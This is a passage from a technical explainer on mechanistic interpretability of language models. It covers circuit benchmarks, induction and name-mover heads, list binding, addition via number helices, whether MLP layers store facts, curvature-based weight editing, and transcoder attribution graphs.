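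Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable but find "no clear winner", since the best method depends on the metric. On IOI in the two smallest models, the entries improved CPR modestly and didn't improve on the best earlier CMD. Selection by stable sign did better in Llama 3.1, with a CPR of 2.39 on IOI compared with 2.04 for EAP-IG-inputs. But on multiple-choice questions in the same model, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG-inputs. The teams also left many combinations of model and task untested. The hybrid ensemble has no scores for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, so these results don't show whether its advantage carries over to larger models.

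### Finding a variable inside an activation

The variable track starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. If a researcher has found the part of the activation that stores this, copying it from the prompt "30+47=", which needs no carry, into "17+25=", which needs one, should change the latter's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted result.

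Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to make these swaps succeed, was the best of the original methods. The table compares its results on a city's language, using Llama 3.1, with those of methods that swap the whole activation, selected neurons, or selected features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

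| What the researchers swapped | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 63% | 70% |
| Selected neurons | 58% | 64% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55% | 57% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 57% |

Swapping the whole activation did badly because it also changed the city's country and continent, and on half of the test prompts an unrelated answer should stay the same. Autoencoder features were no better than neurons on most tasks, which raises the question of whether they are the right units. For the carried digit, every method was near chance in Gemma 2 and only somewhat better in Llama 3.1. The models may not use a carried digit, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't pick out.

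The only team to enter this track of the competition added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average for a city's language to 72 percent. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. Flexible probes have the same weakness. With non-linear DAS, a successful swap doesn't show that the model has the variable, because the method was trained to make swaps succeed.

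## What do known circuits do with their input?

To explain how a circuit works, researchers have to go beyond listing its important edges and find out what each component reads, what it writes, and how the next one uses the result. They have done this in most detail for a few simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence or choosing between two names.

### Repeating a sequence

Take the made-up sequence "zup fen dax wob zup", with each word as one token. No model can have memorised it, yet a transformer with an induction circuit will predict "fen". The general pattern is [A][B] ... [A], which the circuit completes with [B]. As in the earlier example with "Mer" and "kel", a previous-token head first marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in a later layer then compares its query at the second "zup" with the key at every position:

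| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query at the second "zup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zup | nothing useful | weak |
| 2 | fen | "follows zup" | strong |
| 3 | dax | "follows fen" | weak |
| 4 | wob | "follows dax" | weak |
| 5 | zup | "follows wob" | weak |

The induction head attends to "fen", where the match is strong, and copies it. It computes its key at "fen" only from the residual stream at that position, so it depends on the previous-token head to record there that "zup" came before.

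*Interpretability in the Wild* tested candidate induction heads in GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Two of the heads attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the logit of the token they attended to. To test whether these induction heads relied on earlier heads, the researchers used path patching to change what the earlier heads contributed to their keys. Changing the contributions of two previous-token heads had a clear effect.

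The standard account of induction heads explains their behaviour well on repeated random tokens, but less well on ordinary text. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, it left most of the heads' effect on web text unexplained. The same heads can also serve another purpose, as in the next circuit.

### Choosing the other name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3 percent of such prompts. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed that the model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, and its main steps are these:

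1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "and", the token after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads. Both groups write down where the first "John" was.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy this information. It changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
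3. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. Changing what the S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

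The signal in step 2 could mean "avoid John" or "avoid the second word". To tell which, the researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When this changed the position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 percent as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When it changed the repeated name but kept the position, the drop was less than 8 percent as large. These heads therefore mainly pass on a pointer to a position, rather than the name itself.

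The account already had known gaps in 2022. The circuit by itself reached 87 percent of the model's logit difference, but it did poorly on a stricter test of completeness. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. A search for counterexamples found a set of heads whose removal left the scores 3.09 logits apart, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. The role of the MLP layers was also unclear. The model still did well with any single MLP layer after the first removed, but failed with all of them removed.

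### What later work changed

Two of the 26 heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10, lower the logit of the right name. The 2022 researchers speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific explanation. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may favour "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the prompt about John and Mary, the name movers promote "Mary", so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

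Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair described earlier. When the three name movers are removed, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the two negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this case to the reduced suppression. Some of the rest comes from backup heads, which seemed to switch on when the name movers failed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested for such a switch by gradually weakening the signal. If a head switches on, its output should stay flat and then rise, but seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach changed linearly, and all seven already opposed the signal in the intact model.

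The proposed algorithm is also too simple. It should fail if a short remark about Mary, such as "Mary was tired", comes before the clause in which John gives her the book, because both names are then repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on such prompts, by an average of 2.1 logits, compared with 3.5 without the remark. The circuit preferred it by 2.7 logits, more than the full model did, but only because the ablation had disabled duplicate detection everywhere except at the second "John".

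The order of the names matters too. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head, they looked for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to a particular token. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. When the recipient came second, as in the prompt about John and Mary, four heads marked that name as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, 9.9 relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups by the wording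 of the sentence instead.

Most of this work explains why GPT-2 small gets the name right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined its mistakes. They set everything outside the 2022 circuit to average values and found that the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. The circuit therefore usually gave the correct name when the model did not. They then searched for missing components and found 63 pairs of a head and a token position. On new prompts, adding these pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. This is a large addition to a circuit of 26 heads, and the model made only 225 errors in 26,000 test prompts, but a circuit without these pairs can't explain why the model chose the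 wrong name.

Other models may use a different number of heads. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, reliably changed the answer to match that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three. Five models with the same design, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. All six chose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time. The token positions that carry the information may be more consistent across models than the heads. In six models from four families, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) could reverse the answer by intervening on part of the activation at the repeated name and at the last token.

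### Remembering what is in the box

A model can choose between John and Mary by detecting which name is repeated. That method doesn't work for "Box D holds the key, box C holds the rose, box A holds the coin, box B holds the lamp. Box D holds the", because every object appears once. The model has to connect each object with its box, which researchers call binding.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises earlier findings. As the model processes a clause that places an object in a box, it gathers information about both at whichever is mentioned last, and attention later retrieves what is needed to answer the question. Prakash and others (2025) called this pattern a "lookback". The prevailing view was that the model retrieved information by position. For example, it would identify that box D was in the first clause, then retrieve the object from that clause.

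Most of the evidence for this came from lists of two or three items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 20 and argued that models combine three signals:

- The positional signal identifies a clause by its place in the list.
- The lexical signal identifies the clause that contains the box in the question.
- The reflexive signal points directly to the object's own token.

All three give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so researchers need patching to tell them apart. In one example, the original prompt is the list above, changed to end with "Box B holds the", so the answer is "lamp". The counterfactual prompt is "Box C holds the key, box D holds the coin, box A holds the rose, box B holds the lamp. Box D holds the", with the answer "coin". The researcher copies the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run.

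| Signal | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | rose |
| Lexical | box D | key |
| Reflexive | the token "coin" | coin |

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional signal largely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many others came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive signals mattered more there, with the lexical signal dominating when the requested item came last in its clause and the reflexive signal dominating when the item came first.

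That difference arises because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The key is in box D", the model therefore can't attach the label "D" to the vector at "key", but it can store a pointer to "key" at "D". To answer a later question about box D, the model can retrieve the pointer and use it to find the object.

The patching result for "coin" would have a simpler explanation if the copied vector already contained the answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by making the counterfactual answer a word that did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not give that word when they patched just before retrieval began, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier vector therefore seems to hold a pointer, which does not work when its target is missing from the prompt.

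The researchers combined the three signals in a formula for the logit of the item in clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three signals indicate, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P, so the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the clause. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B and compared its predictions with the model's on held-out combinations. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored about 0.95. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every clause the same probability.

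The same mixture of signals appeared in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so this result is broader than the circuit for names. It is also less detailed, because the main experiments replaced the whole vector at the last token, which shows which signals reach that point but not which heads put them there. Lengthening the text with filler sentences between the clauses weakened the lexical signal and made the positional one more diffuse.

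### Adding two numbers

To complete "23 + 45 =", a language model must produce 68, which it can't copy because the number isn't in the prompt. Researchers have proposed two explanations of how models do this, both for sums that are a single token.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) explains addition by a "bag of heuristics". In the circuit for arithmetic, it found important MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it, so no single neuron needs to compute the sum. For example, one neuron might raise the logits of all answers ending in 8 and another those of all answers from 60 to 75, so that only 68 gets support from both. In a test of this explanation, disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a given prompt harmed accuracy on that prompt more than disabling other neurons did.

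Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), start from how models represent numbers. They found that several models place numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods. On a circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees:

- 23 is at 23 × 36 = 828 degrees, which is the same as 108.
- 45 is at 45 × 36 = 1,620 degrees, which is the same as 180.
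- Adding the angles gives 288 degrees, the position of every number ending in 8.

On a circle with period 100, each step of 1 is a turn of 3.6 degrees, so 23 is at 82.8 degrees and 45 is at 162 degrees. These angles add up to 244.8 degrees, the position of 68. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers by combining their helices in this way. As evidence, they showed that patching in activations built from a fitted helix reproduced much of the effect of the real activations.

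"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not isolate how the model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. Adding the vectors is not enough. On the period-10 circle, 23 is at 108 degrees and 45 is at 180, so the sum of their vectors points to 144 degrees, but 68 is at 288. The model must therefore use some non-linear step, probably in the MLP layers.

The two accounts are compatible to a large extent, because a neuron that reads a helix can behave like a heuristic. One example is a neuron with the activation

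ReLU(cos(36° × (a + b) − 288°))

The neuron's activation peaks at 1 when a + b ends in 8, falls to 0.81 when the sum ends in 7 or 9, and is zero when it ends in 3. Someone who looks only at when the neuron fires would call it a rough detector for sums ending in 8. Other neurons, responding to circles with other periods, could narrow the answer further. The helix would then describe the neurons' input, and the heuristics would describe their responses.

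Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons are parts of one general procedure or a collection of separately learned patterns. A general procedure should work about equally well for all pairs of numbers in its range, while a collection could have gaps where few patterns apply. Models may also use both. Beckmann and Queloz argue that general mechanisms in language models coexist with simple heuristics rather than replace them.

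Neither account requires the model to carry a one, as people do on paper. This may partly explain why the benchmark in the previous section had so little success finding a carried digit.

### Same weights, different content

All four circuits use fixed weights to handle content that changes with the prompt. A head's query and key matrices stay the same, but the attention scores A_ij they produce depend on the tokens. If "gip" replaces "fen" in the made-up sequence, the induction head copies "gip". If the key and the rose swap boxes, the same weights should retrieve the rose for box D. In the addition task, the two numbers determine which neurons fire, but the vectors those neurons write to promote "68" come from the weights. In the other three tasks, the answer is already in the prompt.

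## Are stored facts and input-processing circuits separate?

It would be convenient if MLP layers stored facts and attention heads only moved information around. A researcher trying to erase a fact would then search the MLP layers, and one trying to change how a model uses a document would study the heads. The architecture doesn't enforce this division, but training could still produce it. If it did, interventions should have these results:

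| Intervention | Expected result if MLP layers store and heads route |
|---|---|
| Damage the MLP weights | The model loses facts but can still copy answers from the prompt |
| Change how strongly a head attends to a word | The answer may change, but only to something that the prompt or an MLP layer supplied |
| Give the MLP layers at "kel" another person's name | The answer changes to that person's language, because the heads have no other source for it |
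| Remove the MLP layers in a task that needs no facts | The model still does the task |

The last prediction already looks doubtful. When researchers removed GPT-2 small's MLP layers together, the model failed to choose between John and Mary. However, removing so much of a model could disrupt almost any ability.

### When the prompt contradicts a fact

A prompt containing a false statement can test whether a model copies from the prompt or recalls a fact from its weights. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying gives "Google" and recall gives "Apple". Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one 96 percent of the time, and Pythia-6.9B did so about 70 percent of the time.

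To find out which parts favoured each answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every layer and head at the last token. In GPT-2 small, the first five layers made almost no difference. In the later layers, attention generally favoured the false answer more strongly than the MLP layers did. In a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) measured the largest contributions at about 1.3 logits for an attention layer and 0.7 for an MLP layer.

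This is compatible with storage in MLP layers, because heads could be moving information that an MLP layer had retrieved at "iPhone". In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer raised the true answer's logit at the subject from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. In Pythia, however, the replication found the true answer most readable around the words "was developed by".

A few heads had most of the influence. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 accounted for 65 percent of layer 9's contribution to the false answer, and 9.9 is also a name mover in the circuit for John and Mary. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70 percent of the network's total contribution to the true answer. They did so through the copy suppression described in the previous section, attending to "Google" and lowering its logit rather than fetching "Apple" from the subject.

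Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in these two heads, which raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent. Changing three heads in Pythia raised the share from 30 to 50 percent. These are large effects for so few attention scores, but the researchers tried four multipliers and kept the best. Multiplying any score above 0.2 by five also gives a value above 1, which unmodified attention never produces.

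Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts even without the false statement. They filtered out prompts like these and largely reproduced the results in both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off the head that most favoured the false answer and, separately, boosted two heads that favoured the true one. These changes raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Llama may use more heads to choose between the two answers, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

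They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". The table shows GPT-2 small's answers with and without the boost to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

| Prompt | Heads | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Boosted | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
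| Question | Boosted | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

Asking a question raised the share of true answers about as much as boosting the heads did. When the prompt was a question, boosting the heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. If these heads retrieved the fact, most of those false answers should have become true. The heads seem to block copying, so the model gives the stored fact only if no other answer is stronger.

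Some of the "facts" were also in the prompt. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers. Product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the maker's name, so a model can answer "Honda" by copying it from the prompt. Boosting the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three subject areas: vehicles, computers, and the internet and telecoms.

### Memory heads and context heads

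According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a separate 2024 study by Jin and others sorted heads into "memory heads", which favour the stored answer, and "context heads", which favour the prompt's. The 2026 paper cautions that these labels describe a head's dominant function, not its only one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Li and others that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the stored answer and the prompt's changes slightly. Disabling a "memory head" may therefore have different effects on different prompts.

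A model may also have a more general control over whether it uses the prompt or its prior knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and others, who fine-tuned models to make this choice and found a single direction in one layer that acted as a continuous "knob" between the two. The fine-tuning may have strengthened this direction, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models depend on it as much.

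The strength of the stored fact also matters. In a regression on cases where the prompt and the stored fact compete, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that the odds of following the prompt fell by 31 to 40 percent for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity.

### Facts in heads and comparisons in MLP layers

A head can promote a remembered answer without storing it. Suppose a head attends only to "kel", where the stream is m + g, with m identifying Merkel and g representing the German language. The head adds W_O W_V(m + g) to the stream at "is". If its matrices turn g into a vector that raises the logit of "German", the head is routing a fact that another component supplied. If they turn m into such a vector, the head's own weights supply the fact. Ablating the head would lower the logit of "German" in both cases.

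Geva and colleagues' finding that many heads map subjects to attributes in their own weights is therefore evidence against the simple hypothesis. Meng and colleagues' evidence that recall depends on the middle MLP layers doesn't rule this out, because those layers could be needed to produce m, which a later head turns into "German". The third test in the opening table would distinguish these cases if it removed g and left m intact, which is hard without knowing both directions.

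*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between two answers that a model had stored, so neither came from the prompt. The researchers selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. Some heads contributed strongly to both, and excluding these shared heads improved one of the intervention methods in every model tested. Heads therefore differ in which stored answer they promote, but this experiment doesn't show whether the answers are in the heads' weights.

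MLP layers also do work that looks more like processing than storage. Hanna and others found in 2023 that GPT-2 small relies mainly on late MLP layers to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The model gets the 17 from the prompt and the knowledge that 18 is larger from its weights. A neuron that responds to "17" and raises the logits of larger numbers is both an entry in a lookup table and a step in a comparison.

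### Deleting rarely used weight directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divided up the weights inside MLP layers instead of comparing MLP layers with attention heads. It used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move away from their trained values. For one memorised passage, curvature can be high in a few directions of weight change. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions has little curvature when averaged over a large body of text. Directions that many texts use have a higher average.

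For a weight matrix W, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g at its output.
2. Calculate the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Find the eigenvectors v_j of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of G, with eigenvalues λ_i.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j. Each term reads one input direction and writes one output direction, and its estimated curvature is λ_i μ_j.
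4. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first term accounts for 60 percent of the total curvature, so a 60 percent threshold would delete the other three.

Merullo and colleagues applied that threshold to the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They then compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

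| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The difference between the second and third rows supports some separation, especially because the tests included TriviaQA questions both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. But the edit did not remove all kinds of fact. Accuracy on rare kinds, such as the chief executives of companies, fell by as much as 78 percent, while accuracy on some common kinds hardly changed. The method seems to separate widely used weights from rarely used ones, and common facts may depend on the widely used weights.

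Arithmetic falls on the same side of the division as stored facts, which is unexpected if we think of it as processing. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its mathematics score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. This result doesn't settle how models add, because the "bag of heuristics" would also involve narrowly used weights, and the helix could too.

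How much a network relies on memory for a task can change during training. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and later suddenly starts solving new ones, usually while becoming simpler internally.

The result fits the first prediction in the opening table, since damaging MLP weights harmed recall more than the use of a supplied text. But Merullo and colleagues did not edit attention weights in the same way, so the result doesn't show that attention heads lack facts. They also chose which layers to edit by testing how well the edit suppressed memorised text. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

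### A direction for reasoning

Reasoning and recall may also be separable in a model's activations. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between activations on questions that mainly need reasoning and those that mainly need recall. They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They used GPT-4o's ratings to sort MMLU-Pro questions into the two groups, then added mathematics problems to the reasoning group and factual questions to the memory group.

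At each layer they calculated

r = (mean activation on reasoning questions) − (mean activation on memory questions)

and changed the model's activations to h′ = h + αr. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate validation questions.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K mathematics problems | 49.0% | 53.1% |
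| Llama 3 8B, PopQA factual questions | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU-Pro reasoning questions | 29.2% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU-Pro memory questions | 37.5% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B, multilingual mathematics problems | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The direction clearly has a causal effect in most of these tests. But the researchers had to specify the type of question for the method, so the gains alone don't establish that the model uses this direction to switch between reasoning and recall. Better evidence comes from varying α on the same questions. As α fell, accuracy rose steadily on the MMLU-Pro memory questions and dropped on GSM8K problems whose numbers had been changed. It dropped less on the original GSM8K problems, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that some of them were in the models' training data.

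The direction could also represent the type of question rather than how the model answers it. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75 percent accuracy, but a classifier that saw only their vocabulary reached 96 percent. Hong and colleagues' direction worked across languages and question formats, which is harder to explain by vocabulary alone.

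Nabi also examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two groups remained just as easy to separate, but the direction that best separated them had turned by about 63 degrees on average. A direction found before further training may therefore work poorly afterwards. Nabi did not test whether either direction affected the model's answers.

### How much separation is there?

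The evidence best supports a separation by function. OLMo-2 lost up to a quarter of its factual recall while keeping nearly all of its ability to use a supplied text, so the two abilities can't depend on exactly the same weights. Some tasks, such as arithmetic, don't fit neatly into either recall or processing.

Weight directions only partly separate stored facts from input-processing circuits. The curvature method ranks directions on a continuous scale, and deleting the lower-ranked ones left most recall intact. The main evidence comes from a few late layers in one family of language models.

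Separation by layer has less support. The competition between "Apple" and "Google" appears late in the network, but the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so it is uncertain where the competition begins. Hochman and colleagues also found that recall can require several layers, and layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 contain both widely and narrowly used directions.

The division between fact-storing MLP layers and input-processing attention heads is at best a tendency. MLP layers probably account for much of the factual recall in the GPT models, but some heads have the relevant mappings in their own weights, and MLP layers also compare and add numbers. A researcher who wants to erase the link between Merkel and German can't rule out the heads without testing them.

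## How is a computation traced through learned features?

Heads and MLP layers are awkward units for explaining a computation because many of them both supply information and process it. Researchers can instead train a second network to break the model's activations into features, then trace how those features influence one another on a particular prompt.

### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned features:

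z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature i has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x. It also has a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation z_i. An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time by minimising

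‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. Suppose one feature accounts for a component of x with length c, and its decoder vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. The best activation is then z = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a component of length 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and one of length 0.4 gets zero. With λ = 4, the larger component gets an activation of only 1. A higher λ leaves fewer features to interpret but loses more of x.

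An SAE describes what an activation contains, not how the model computed it. To connect a feature before an MLP layer with one after it, a researcher has to trace the connection through thousands of neurons, and it changes with the prompt because different prompts activate different neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), avoid this with a transcoder. It has the same equations as an SAE, but x is the MLP layer's input and the target is the layer's output. If d is one feature's decoder vector and e is the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer, the first feature contributes z(d · e) to the second at the same token. Only the activation z depends on the prompt, so a researcher can calculate d · e for every pair of features without running the model.

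Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

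a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^k holds the activations of layer k's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the sum of all layers' reconstruction errors and a penalty of λ tanh(c‖W_dec,i‖a_i) for each feature i, where c is a constant and W_dec,i contains all of the feature's decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

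A model often repeats the same information in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace the repetitions with one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the CLT used only features in the first layer. The CLT's version is easier to read but may be less accurate, because the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT leaves it out.

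| Largest CLT for each model | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

### Making one prompt linear

Putting the CLT in place of all the MLP layers gives a "replacement model", but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct it to make a local replacement model:

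1. Run the original model and save every head's attention scores and the numbers that the normalisation steps divide by. Treat these as constants from now on.
2. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction.
3. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. This difference is a constant called an error node.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, whatever the quality of the features, because the error nodes make up for anything the features miss. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work the same way, and they can respond differently as soon as an activation changes.

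With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is addition or multiplication by a constant. The input to a feature t, before the threshold, is then the sum of its incoming edges, each of which is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source feature s. The effective weight w adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream or attention heads but not through other features. Suppose a head at the last token gives "Dallas" half of its attention. If the Dallas feature's decoder vector, after multiplication by the head's W_V and W_O, has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector, this route has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

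These edges form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. In a small example graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the "say Austin" feature raises the logit of "Austin".

| Edge | Activation × weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 2 × 2 | 4 |
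| "capital" → "say a capital" | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| "Dallas" → "say Austin" | 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error node → "say Austin" | constant | 0.5 |

The last four edges sum to 4, which is the activation of "say Austin" if its threshold is lower. Half of that sum comes from "Texas" and an eighth comes directly from "Dallas". Since "Texas" itself comes entirely from "Dallas", the total influence of "Dallas" is 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5 percent. The error node's influence is 12.5 percent.

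The sum is exact for this prompt but doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a feature. Without "Texas", the input to "say Austin" would be 2. If "say Austin" had a threshold of 2.5, it would switch off completely instead of falling by half.

Real graphs can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output as above, using the absolute sizes of the edges, and remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

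### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

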